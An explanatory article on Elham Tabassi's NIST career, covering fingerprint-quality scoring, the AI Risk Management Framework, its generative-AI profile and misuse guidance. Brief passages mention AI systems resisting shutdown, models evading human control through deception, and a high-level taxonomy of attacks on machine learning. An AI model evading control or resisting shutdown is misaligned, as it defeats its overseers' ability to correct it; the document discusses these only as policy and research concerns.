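# Elham Tabassi and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

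## From fingerprint images to a federal AI programme, 1999 to 2020

Elham Tabassi is an Iranian-born electrical engineer who spent more than 25 years at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and led the writing of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. She earned a bachelor's degree at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, moved to the United States in 1994, and earned a master's in electrical and electronics engineering at Santa Clara University. She joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist, according to *Elham Tabassi*, her staff biography at Brookings, the Washington research institute where she now works. She later became chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, then its associate director for emerging technologies, and finally NIST's chief AI advisor. Her early work at NIST was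 in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their fingerprints, faces or irises.

### What NIST does

NIST is a nonregulatory agency of the US Commerce Department that works on measurement science, standards and technology. Quartz, introducing an interview with Tabassi, wrote that the agency's measurements and tools define products from atomic clocks to election security technology. Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure a defined property under defined conditions with a known uncertainty. Physicists settled all of this long ago for length and frequency, but in the early 2000s researchers had not yet agreed on how to define the quality of a fingerprint image.

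A technical standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) takes this definition from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. In the United States, the private sector does most of the drafting, in committees open to many parties, and federal agencies contribute requirements and technical expertise. The standards are voluntary and acquire legal force only when another authority writes them into a regulation or a purchasing contract. An agency with no power to regulate companies can therefore still have considerable influence over what they build, and Tabassi's fingerprint work is a fairly clear example.

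### Scoring a fingerprint by what a matcher will do with it

A fingerprint matcher compares two images, mainly by their minutiae (the points where a ridge ends or splits), and returns a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the images as coming from the same finger. NIST had run tests under the Patriot Act, the 2001 US counter-terrorism law, and found that every system's accuracy varied widely, partly because of image quality. An official who learned immediately that an image was bad could take it again. But most researchers checked their quality measures against human judgements of how the images looked. This was slow and subjective, and NIST's own archive held about 68 million prints.

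Tabassi, Wilson and Watson (2004), in *Fingerprint Image Quality*, defined quality differently, as a prediction of how well a matcher will perform on the image. A handsome print that matchers cannot use is a poor one on this definition. To make the idea computable they needed a figure for how well a matcher had in fact performed on a given image. Raw similarity scores are hard to compare, since vendors use unrelated scales: in the team's tests the acceptance threshold was 0.24 for one product and 2,700 for another. So they set the image's genuine score (against another print of the same finger) beside its non-match scores (against prints from other people):

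normalised match score = (genuine score − mean of non-match scores) ÷ standard deviation of non-match scores

Suppose, for example, that a print scores 90 against its owner's stored print, while its scores against strangers' prints average 10 with a standard deviation of 8. Its normalised score is (90 − 10) ÷ 8 = 10. A smudged print of the same finger that scores 50 against the stored print, with the same scores against strangers, gets (50 − 10) ÷ 8 = 5. Its genuine score is much closer to the strangers' scores, so a matcher is more likely to confuse them.

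Calculating this figure takes a matcher and a whole gallery of other people's prints. The team's program, NFIQ (short for NIST Fingerprint Image Quality), predicts it from the single image before any matching happens. The program divides the image into small blocks and grades each from 0 to 4, marking down blocks with low contrast, no clear ridge direction or tightly curving ridges. It also detects minutiae and assigns each a reliability between 0.01 and 0.99. Eleven numbers come out of this:

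- the count of blocks graded 1 or better, which measures the usable area of the print;
- the total number of minutiae;
- five counts of minutiae that reach a reliability of 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9;
- the shares of the usable area graded 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The total number of minutiae can be a very misleading measure of a print's quality by itself. One print that looked poor to the team produced 182 minutiae, while one that looked good produced 57, but all 182 had a reliability below 0.5.

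No single feature predicted the normalised match score well. The best had a rank correlation of 0.39 with it, and none of the regression models the team tried explained more than 30% of the variance. They therefore stopped trying to predict the exact score and divided the range into five bins, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), placing the boundaries by inspection. They then trained a small neural network, with eleven inputs and 22 hidden nodes, to assign each image to a bin. They chose five bins as a compromise, because they thought a matcher very sensitive to image quality would need eight to ten levels and an insensitive one only three.

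Training labels derived from one vendor's scores might have taught the network that vendor's quirks, so Tabassi and colleagues kept only images that three different matchers had put in the same bin. A low score comes from comparing two images, and often only one of them is bad. The team therefore trained the network once with equal weights, used its predictions to tell which image in each pair was worse, and trained it again with the better image's weight set to zero.

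They tested NFIQ on 14 matching systems and 20 sets of prints. The table gives results for two of the systems on right index fingerprints from US border entry points, which the team had kept out of training. The true accept rate is the share of genuine pairs a system accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of pairs from different people that it wrongly accepts.

| NFIQ level | Images | Cogent matcher: true accept | Cogent matcher: false accept | NIST matcher: true accept | NIST matcher: false accept |
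|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (excellent) | 1,637 | 99.7% | 0.37% | 98.9% | 1.90% |
| 2 (very good) | 1,999 | 99.4% | 0.83% | 97.2% | 1.38% |
| 3 (good) | 2,122 | 99.3% | 1.31% | 91.8% | 0.85% |
| 4 (fair) | 134 | 95.0% | 2.16% | 71.4% | 0.39% |
| 5 (poor) | 108 | 92.6% | 4.77% | 43.5% | 0.20% |

True accepts fell as image quality fell for every matcher, though we would not read too much into the exact figures for the two lowest levels, which rest on little more than a hundred images each. False accepts rose on bad images for five of the matchers, including Cogent's, fell for four others, and showed no pattern for the remaining five. NFIQ was thus good at predicting when a system would fail to recognise the right person, but much less dependable at predicting when it would admit the wrong person. Even on excellent images, few systems accepted more than 99.6% of genuine pairs, so some errors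 had causes that NFIQ did not capture.

Federal agencies soon had a use for NFIQ in employees' identity cards. Tabassi explained in a slide presentation that NIST's specification for the cards requires the operator taking the prints to check both index fingers and both thumbs with NFIQ. If any of the four scores worse than 3, the operator must capture the images again, up to three more times.

### NFIQ 2 and the international standard

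NIST began developing a replacement in 2011 with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, its Federal Criminal Police Office and several research organisations. It released the software in 2016, and Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues (2021) published the full account in *NFIQ 2*. The team of eleven implemented 155 quality features from the research literature and kept fourteen, including the regularity of ridge and valley widths and the continuity of ridge direction from one block to the next. The output became a score from 0 to 100.

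NFIQ 2 also used a different learning method, a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on an answer. The team trained it on 6,629 images at the two extremes of utility. The high-utility images had the best rating from the original NFIQ and genuine match scores in the 90th percentile for every matcher in the study. The low-utility images had the worst NFIQ rating and genuine match scores so low that a matcher set to allow one false match in 10,000 would have rejected them. An image's NFIQ 2 score is the forest's estimated probability that it belongs to the high-utility class, multiplied by 100. A score of 50 therefore means that the two classes were estimated to be equally likely, and it does not translate directly into an error rate. Because the team used original NFIQ ratings to help select the training images, the new scores partly reflect the old measure. On another 99,797 randomly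 chosen images, higher NFIQ 2 scores were associated with higher genuine match scores.

NFIQ 2 is valid only for flat impressions at 500 dots per inch, from optical scanners or inked cards. In slides from the same year, Tabassi (2021) noted that such an algorithm had been hard to build because low-quality training images were scarce and the meaning of "sufficient quality" differed between enrolling a person and verifying someone already enrolled.

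ISO and IEC had by then split biometric quality into three components: the character of the source (a scarred finger has poor character), the image's fidelity to that source, and utility, the image's predicted contribution to a system's performance. NFIQ 2 measures utility, which is very close to the 2004 definition. Its features went into ISO/IEC 29794-4, the standard for finger image quality, and its source code became the reference implementation, the working version developers can check their own against. NIST now pairs version 2.3 of the software with the standard's 2024 edition. Tabassi and colleagues list the European Union's visa system, Interpol and India's national identity authority among the users of NFIQ.

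### A programme for AI, and a plan for its standards

NFIQ worked because someone could always check whether two prints came from the same finger, which gave the quality score something definite to predict. The programme on trustworthy AI that Tabassi helped to start in 2018 had no comparable check. Companies and governments were then issuing many statements of principle about fairness, accountability and safety, but there was little agreement on how to test for them.

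Tabassi told TIME in 2023 that NIST set up the programme in 2018 and 2019, after the advances in deep learning, through an internal competition. She proposed "to go from principles to practice" by working out the building blocks behind terms such as "responsible" and "ethical". Her team began with research on bias and the security of AI systems. Brookings (2025) credits her with leading the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab in 2018, which appears to be the same effort under another name.

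The first large assignment came from the White House. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI. It told the Commerce Department to have NIST plan how the federal government should take part in developing AI technical standards. NIST released a draft on 2 July, received comments from more than 40 organisations, and submitted the final plan on 9 August, with Tabassi as the first of four authors.

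*U.S. Leadership in AI* (Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues, 2019) named nine areas in which AI needed standards. Four concern measurement and risk: metrics, performance testing and reporting methods, safety, and risk management. The other five are trustworthiness, networking, human interaction with AI systems, data and knowledge, and shared concepts and terms. Networking could borrow mature standards from other technologies, while standards bodies were only starting to consider trustworthiness. The paper said that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited, and that it was unclear whether the science could yet support standards on societal and ethical questions.

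The plan's discussion of timing is probably its most useful part for a reader today. A committee that writes a standard too early may lock in something nobody yet understands and hold back better designs, while one that waits too long may find that dominant companies have already built their own methods into the market, so that nobody adopts even a sound standard. The plan gives no test for telling which error is more likely. It does advise agencies to choose among four levels of involvement in each effort (monitoring, participating, influencing and leading) and to join early, when a committee decides its scope and leadership.

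NIST made four recommendations to the government:

- Coordinate the agencies' work on AI standards, under a Standards Coordinator, and train federal staff for it.
- Fund research on how to put the aspects of trustworthiness into standards, including metrics and data sets for reliability and robustness.
- Expand partnerships with industry and universities, with more shared benchmarks and testbeds.
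- Promote American priorities abroad and work with like-minded countries, while tracking what other governments do.

The last of these partly concerns competition between countries. The plan warns that some governments manage standards centrally and use them to favour domestic industry, at times at the expense of an open market. It mainly sets out how to build the capacity to write standards, and contains no metric for trustworthiness and no threshold that an AI system must meet.

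The plan had asked the interagency subcommittee on machine learning and AI to appoint a federal AI standards coordinator. Tabassi became the first, according to Brookings, and she also co-chaired the subcommittee. She sat on the National AI Research Resource Task Force too, which Congress had set up to plan shared computing power and data for AI researchers, many of whom could not afford what the large companies had. The task force recommended in its final report in January 2023 that the government build such a resource.

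### A vocabulary for attacks on machine learning

In October 2019 NIST released a draft on the security of systems that learn from data. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was intended to give researchers one set of terms for deliberate attempts to make such systems fail or leak information. Tabassi was the first author, and her four co-authors came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Together they reviewed more than a dozen existing surveys of the field and merged the surveys' categories under three headings: attacks, defences and consequences.

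The draft sorts attacks by target, technique and how much the attacker knows. The target may be a physical sensor, the data in digital form, or the model itself. Some techniques interfere with what a model learns during training, while others try to mislead the finished model or extract information from it. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "black box", where the attacker sees little beyond the model's outputs, to "white box", where the attacker knows its inner workings. The draft also groups defences by whether they apply during training or use.

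Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated them because what happens also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. Their three headings correspond to the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts in NIST's existing guide to risk assessment in computer security. The guide also covers how likely each harm is, but Tabassi and colleagues did not try to quantify likelihoods or consequences, and they expected the risk to depend heavily on where an organisation used the system.

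NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. Tabassi was not an author. The latest edition, published on 24 March 2025, treats attacks on predictive AI separately from attacks on generative AI, which produces text or images.

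## Writing the AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 to 2023

Tabassi's research programme became a legal assignment when Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The Act directed NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST's 2019 plan had listed risk management among the areas that needed standards, but had also warned that nobody could yet measure trustworthiness well, so NIST had to write the framework without good measurements of it.

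### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST began work on the framework in July 2021, according to FedScoop's *NIST targeting early 2023 launch of new AI risk management framework*. It first issued a public request for information, then released a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August. It held three workshops and published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

Tabassi described the consultation in Pozza and Scott's *AI Risk Management* (2023), a podcast interview by two partners of the law firm Wiley. Over 18 months NIST heard from more than 240 organisations and received more than 600 sets of comments. Her team sought out psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists and statisticians. According to the programme of a March 2022 workshop, published by NIST (2022), she opened the second day, and panellists from Microsoft,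 Wells Fargo and Accenture then discussed how a company builds a culture of risk management.

Tabassi was then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In *Trustworthy AI*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee on 29 September 2022, Tabassi (2022) called herself the lead for NIST's trustworthy and responsible AI programme. The framework's title page names no author, but NIST's citation record for Tabassi (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, lists her as the only author. TIME put her on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, with a profile mostly about the framework. But hundreds of commenters influenced the text, so her testimony and interviews are a better guide to her own opinions.

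Some questions at the hearing went well beyond the draft. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Representative Deborah Ross asked about image generators trained on artists' work without payment or consent. Tabassi replied that NIST had received comments on the problem and would discuss it in future drafts. Under the final version, organisations should have policies on infringing other people's intellectual property, and a note adds that copyright may cover training data. Representative Brad Sherman asked whether anyone was studying how to build useful computers while preventing general intelligence, self-awareness or a survival instinct. Tabassi said she knew of no such research at NIST or elsewhere, although there was already a small literature on keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown.

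### Risk, and how much of it to accept

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Tabassi's example for TIME was face recognition, which carries much less risk when it unlocks a phone than when the police use it. A false match might be equally likely in both cases, but it can do far more harm in a police investigation. Consequences can also be good, and she told Pozza and Scott that risk management is as much about maximising benefits as about minimising harms.

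The framework sets no level of acceptable risk. NIST uses the term "risk tolerance" for an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. An organisation should first follow any limits that laws, regulators or its profession have already set. If there are none, it should define a "reasonable" tolerance for itself. Tabassi said in the podcast that "how much, for example, private is private" depends on the use and the organisation's appetite for risk.

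The framework comes closest to setting a limit in its passage on unacceptable risk. If a system is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, organisations should safely stop developing and using it until they have the danger under control. NIST doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be before this applies, and because the framework is voluntary, each organisation decides for itself.

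### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

Tabassi's team drew its list of characteristics from existing statements of principle, including those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's proposed AI Act. A trustworthy AI system is:

- **Valid and reliable:** objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required.
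- **Safe:** under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it resists attack and can withstand unexpected changes, or at least fails gracefully.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people can get information about the system and its outputs, which they need in order to hold anyone responsible.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how it produced an output and what the output means in context.
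- **Privacy-enhanced:** its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its developers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, protecting privacy can make a system less accurate, which may in turn affect fairness. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but the choice depends on values, and NIST asks only that organisations make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic. This is slightly at odds with its advice to balance them, since a company that gives up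 some privacy for accuracy has weakened one of the seven.

### The sociotechnical view

Tabassi emphasized what she calls the sociotechnical nature of AI, meaning that a system's effects come from the people and institutions around it as well as from its code. She told Congress that accuracy alone cannot show whether deploying a system is warranted, and that the tolerance for error drops as the potential harm rises. She told Pozza and Scott that she wanted people to ask "who is left out and why" as well as whether the technology works. Although her fingerprint work had reduced image quality to a single number, she said that characteristics such as privacy, safety and bias "cannot be reduced to a single threshold or metric or number".

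The framework takes a sociotechnical view throughout. It divides bias into three kinds, following a NIST report of March 2022. Systemic bias comes from the norms and practices of institutions, computational and statistical bias from data and algorithms, and human-cognitive bias from the way people interpret a system's output. Tabassi said in the podcast that most work on bias dealt only with the computational kind, which researchers know best how to measure. The framework also tells organisations to consult the communities a system affects, and to give people a way to report problems and appeal against its results. An appendix on how people and AI systems work together warns that the combination can produce more biased decisions than either would alone.

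At the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing, Tabassi applied this to a cancer-screening tool. She started with accuracy, then turned to whether the tool disadvantages some groups of patients, whether it is secure, and whether anyone could infer patients' private data from the model. She said a physician, a technician and a patient would each need a different explanation of the same result.

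### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The practical advice falls under four functions. NIST took this structure from its Cybersecurity Framework because, as Tabassi told Pozza and Scott, that document had been very well received. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something an organisation should have done or put in place.

| Function | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
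|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities, trains staff, and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk |
| Map | 18 | Records the system's purpose, its setting, the laws that apply, the people it may affect, and the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Measure | 22 | Chooses metrics, tests the system for the seven characteristics, and documents the results and whatever it could not measure |
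| Manage | 13 | Decides whether to proceed, responds to the most serious risks, and monitors the system in use |

Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to turn to Map next, but they may take the functions in any order, repeat them, or use only some of the subcategories.

An invented example shows how the functions fit together. A company uses an AI tool to screen job applications from 400 men and 400 women. The tool advances 200 of the men (50%) and 120 of the women (30%), so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's.

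Under Govern, the company has already identified which discrimination laws apply and put an executive in charge of the decision. Under Map, it writes down what the tool is for, how likely the tool is to reject good candidates unfairly, and how much harm this would do. It also documents its risk tolerance, which in this example is that the ratio should not fall below 0.8.

Under Measure, the company tests for bias and records the ratio of 0.6 with a measure of uncertainty. The gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 27, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. People other than the tool's front-line developers should take part in the assessment. The company also notes what it has not measured, such as whether the men and women were equally qualified. Even a ratio of 1 would not prove the tool fair, since NIST points out that a system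 with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

Under Manage, the company decides whether to keep using the tool. It can reduce the risk (by retraining the tool, for example), transfer it, avoid it by going back to human screeners, or accept it. It documents the decision and any remaining risk, and maintains a way to switch the tool off.

The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal employment guidance of 1978, not from the framework. Under that rule, a lower ratio generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance 160 women to reach 0.8. A second company, in a country with no such rule, might set its tolerance at 0.5, record the same result of 0.6, and keep the tool. NIST would want that tolerance to be "reasonable", but the framework provides no way to determine whether 0.5 is. Both companies would have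 measured the ratio and documented a decision, as the framework recommends.

### The Playbook, the Roadmap and the Resource Center

NIST wrote the Playbook to help organisations put the framework into practice. It gives suggested actions, references and documentation advice for each subcategory, and NIST planned to update it every six months. The Roadmap, published with the framework, lists the work still to do. Tabassi said its top three items were alignment with international standards, better testing methods, and profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology, sector or use. A hiring profile, for instance, would make every subcategory specific to hiring. On 30 March 2023, NIST opened the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, a website for all this material, and released the first complete Playbook. NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028 but is already revising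 it.

### A process without a required result

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, made the main criticism of this kind of document in Rozenshtein, Choi and Patja's *Bryan Choi on NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2024), a podcast about NIST's work on cybersecurity, software and AI. He said that from the 1960s to the 1980s, NIST tried to make software developers work in a uniform way. Each standard took three to five years, while the industry moved much faster, and NIST estimated that this work used about 80% of its budget. The government gave up the approach between 1987 and 1995 and turned to buying commercial software.

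Later presidents again asked NIST for standards, with very short deadlines and, in Choi's view, too little money. NIST responded with frameworks that tell organisations to identify, measure and reduce their risks. Choi called the result "pluralistic do whatever you want to do", with a shared vocabulary. He had become sceptical when Ohio offered companies protection from lawsuits over data breaches if they complied with a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. He wondered what a company would have to do differently to qualify.

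Most of the outcomes in NIST's AI framework are things an organisation has done, even though NIST calls the framework "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", which sounds like the opposite of a process. For example, the fairness outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results, so a company can achieve it with a very unfair tool. A few subcategories name a property of the system, such as being valid, reliable or safe, but NIST lets the organisation decide how much evidence is enough. The hiring example therefore largely supports Choi.

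Tabassi argues that AI has too many uses for one set of requirements. She told TIME that a prescriptive measure would be very restrictive, would not suit every purpose and could stifle innovation. At the 2022 hearing, Representative Don Beyer asked whether it was naive to think that the framework could stay voluntary indefinitely. Tabassi replied that organisations would adopt it if they found it valuable, that those who had helped write it would have a stake in it, and that NIST is not a regulator. Beyer said that the question would ultimately come back to Congress. Another witness, Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI helps businesses govern their AI systems, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that even companies trying to regulate themselves did not know what good practice looked like.

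Tabassi's reply is a strong argument against one pass mark for every use of AI, but a much weaker one against a pass mark for a single use, such as hiring. She does not seem to have opposed pass marks of the second kind. She told TIME that the right safeguards would combine a common approach to risk across sectors with standards and policy for particular uses. Version 1.0 supplied the common approach and left the specific requirements to later profiles and other authorities.

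### Whether standards like this work

In late 2023 Tabassi said that many major companies were using the framework, but she named only Microsoft, which had said publicly that it had aligned its practices with the framework. She told TIME that measuring the framework's effectiveness was personally important to her, and that tracking the use of a voluntary tool was very difficult. Knowing which companies use the framework would also not be enough to measure its effectiveness, since a company can follow every subcategory without making its systems any safer. NIST had left the evaluation of effectiveness to future work when it published the framework.

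NIST commissioned a report from Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, on how to evaluate the development of AI standards. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, published three years after the framework, Lane (2026) still found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and most of it was descriptive. She called the literature on emerging technologies such as AI "even more scarce or nonexistent". Her report deals with documents from standards bodies such as ISO rather than NIST's framework, but anyone evaluating the framework would face much the same problems.

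Lane proposes that evaluators first explain how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, then estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose firms using a standard cut their serious errors from 10 to 6 per thousand decisions in a year, while comparable firms without it went from 10 to 8. The standard's effect is then a reduction of 2 per thousand, because errors also fell by 2 at the firms without it. Finding comparable firms is the hard part, because firms that volunteer for a standard may already be more careful than the rest. A result from one industry also may not hold in another. Evaluators must also decide what to count as an error, which Lane notes may depend on human factors particular to a field such as hiring. Economists have used these methods for years to study social and medical programmes, but nobody had yet applied Lane's approach to a standard.

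## Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025

In October 2023, nine months after NIST published the framework, Tabassi testified to two House subcommittees about how to measure the seven characteristics it describes. She repeated that accuracy alone cannot justify deploying a system. She added in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* that each characteristic needs its own measurements, and that NIST was doing only a small part of the research required. NIST planned to begin by asking people which harms a technology might cause in a particular use, then to assemble data that would let developers detect those harms.

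She also cited the Text Retrieval Conference as an example of what public testing can achieve. NIST runs the conference, which gives researchers shared collections of documents for testing search technology. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent about 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009.

### What she said about testing in 2024

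In interviews in the spring of 2024, Tabassi described three ways to test an AI system. In a laboratory test, evaluators run test data through the system outside its normal setting to get a baseline of what it can do and how it fails. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In field testing, which she compared to the testing of medicines, the intended users try the system where they will use it. Nobody could do all of this for every use of a general-purpose model, so she wanted standard methods and test environments that other organisations could use. She called measurement and evaluation the biggest gap in AI, though she admitted that working for a measurement agency might bias her.

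Tabassi was optimistic that finding failures leads to better technology. In Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024), she said that early face recognition programs failed when a person looked away from the camera, and that developers fixed the problem once NIST had quantified it. The comparison is encouraging but not exact, because evaluators could check face and fingerprint matches against known correct answers but have no such answers for whether a chatbot is safe. When the interviewer asked whether chatbots were making fewer false statements, Tabassi replied that NIST had not yet run that test.

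She also worried about laws that require AI to be safe or non-discriminatory without explaining what that means or how to test for it. She told Washington AI Network that without standards, courts would have to decide, "and that's not the way we wanted to go".

### What the order required of NIST

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most of the agency's tasks had a deadline of 270 days, which fell on 26 July 2024. The table shows NIST's progress on six of them by the end of 2024.

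| Task | What NIST released |
|---|---|
| A companion to the AI framework for generative AI | Final version, 26 July 2024 |
| A companion to NIST's guide to secure software development | Final version, 26 July 2024 |
| A plan for global engagement on AI standards | Final version, 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines on managing the risks of "dual-use foundation models" | First draft, 26 July 2024 |
| A report on labelling and detecting synthetic content | Final version, 20 November 2024 |
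| Guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, a way to share facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about its members | Draft, 11 December 2023 |

NIST also had to start an initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities, help provide places to test AI systems, and work with industry on guidelines for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control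 through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

NIST's guidance was to remain voluntary, but other parts of the order would have given it some legal force. Companies had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to work the AI framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told other officials to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory. This was a considerable change from a year earlier, when Tabassi, the framework's main author, told Congress that companies would adopt it if they found it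 valuable.

### Chief technology officer and chief AI advisor

The government created the AI Safety Institute within NIST to carry out much of this work. On 7 February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Tabassi as its chief technology officer. Kelly was a White House economic adviser who had helped shape the order. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Tabassi would lead the institute's main technical programmes, including research, guidance and evaluations of advanced language models.

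The same announcement called her NIST's chief AI advisor, so she held both posts. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* still listed her as chief technology officer on 16 April, when Raimondo added five people to the institute's leadership, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Washington AI Network used both titles on 7 May. In October, Practical AI's *The path towards trustworthy AI* (2024) introduced her only as chief AI advisor, as did Brookings when it announced her appointment there in January 2025. NIST does not appear to have announced when she left the institute post.

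NIST was short of money. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that the agency was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out important parts of the order. Tabassi told Washington AI Network that her team's size limited what it could do. The institute got some of its outside help from its consortium, which then had about 270 members, including large AI companies, universities and civil society groups.

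### The Generative AI Profile

NIST had begun work on generative AI before the order. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Tabassi's team was finishing the framework, and the team asked outside experts whether it was already out of date. The experts said it was still relevant, but that NIST should also cover risks particular to generative models. NIST set up a public working group in June 2023, and about 1,000 people had joined by October.

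The result was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). Its official citation lists Tabassi sixth of eight authors. She clearly contributed, but the order of names does not suggest that she was the main writer.

The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What can go wrong |
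|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | People get easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons |
| Confabulation | The system presents false content with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It produces threats, incitement, or encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | It leaks personal information or works it out from other data |
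| Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses large amounts of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | It works worse for some groups or languages, or its outputs are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People rely on it too much, distrust it needlessly or become emotionally attached |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content becomes cheap to produce and spread |
| Information security | Hacking becomes easier, and the model itself is open to attack |
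| Intellectual property | It copies protected work or exposes trade secrets |
| Obscene or abusive content | It makes sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and components | Nobody can trace or properly vet the data and software it was built from |

More than 200 suggested actions follow, sorted under the framework's four functions. Each has a code and is tagged with the risks it addresses. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of the Govern function.

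NIST calls a model's false answers "confabulation" rather than "hallucination", a word some commenters thought made the system sound human. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and a likely word can still make a statement false. The problem is worse in long, open-ended answers and in specialist subjects. The model may also invent citations or reasoning that make a false answer more convincing. In NIST's example, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

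Three of the Govern actions tagged with this risk would apply to a hospital that wanted to use such a tool:

- **GV-1.3-002:** set minimum standards of performance, and check them before approving the tool for use.
- **GV-4.1-001:** keep improving the way the hospital measures the risk, with techniques such as changing one detail of a prompt to see how the output changes.
- **GV-5.1-002:** inform users about their interaction with the system before it starts, especially where the stakes are high.

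Suppose the hospital decides that at most 1 summary in 200 (0.5%) may contain an invented finding. If its staff check 100 summaries and find no errors, they still haven't shown that the tool meets that limit. With no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, which is 3% here. The staff would need about 600 error-free summaries to lower that bound to 0.5%. They would also have to agree on what counts as an invented finding. The suggested action specifies neither the error limit nor the sample size, so the hospital has to choose both, as the company in the hiring example chose its own tolerance.

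NIST cited "the generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety" as the reason. Its working group had also concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents. The actions mostly deal with these subjects, and many of the framework's subcategories have no actions.

A larger gap is that the twelve risks do not include models that evade human control through deception, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model. NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence, and left out "speculative" ones that might come with more advanced systems. It did include weapons information, although it judged from the research then available that language models gave little help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. A risk list based on evidence from mid-2024 needs frequent revision,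 and NIST said that later versions might add risks.

### Misuse of the most capable models

The AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1, covers the deliberate use of models to cause harm and is aimed mainly at their developers. Under its seven objectives, a developer should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, prevent theft of the model, measure the misuse risk, make sure that risk is under control before release, respond to misuse after release, and be open about all of this.

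The hardest cases are open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Developers can watch for misuse and block accounts when a model runs on their own servers, but not when others run downloaded copies, and they cannot recall the weights after publishing them. Guidance that relies on monitoring may therefore make open release look irresponsible by default, even though it lets outside researchers study and improve the models.

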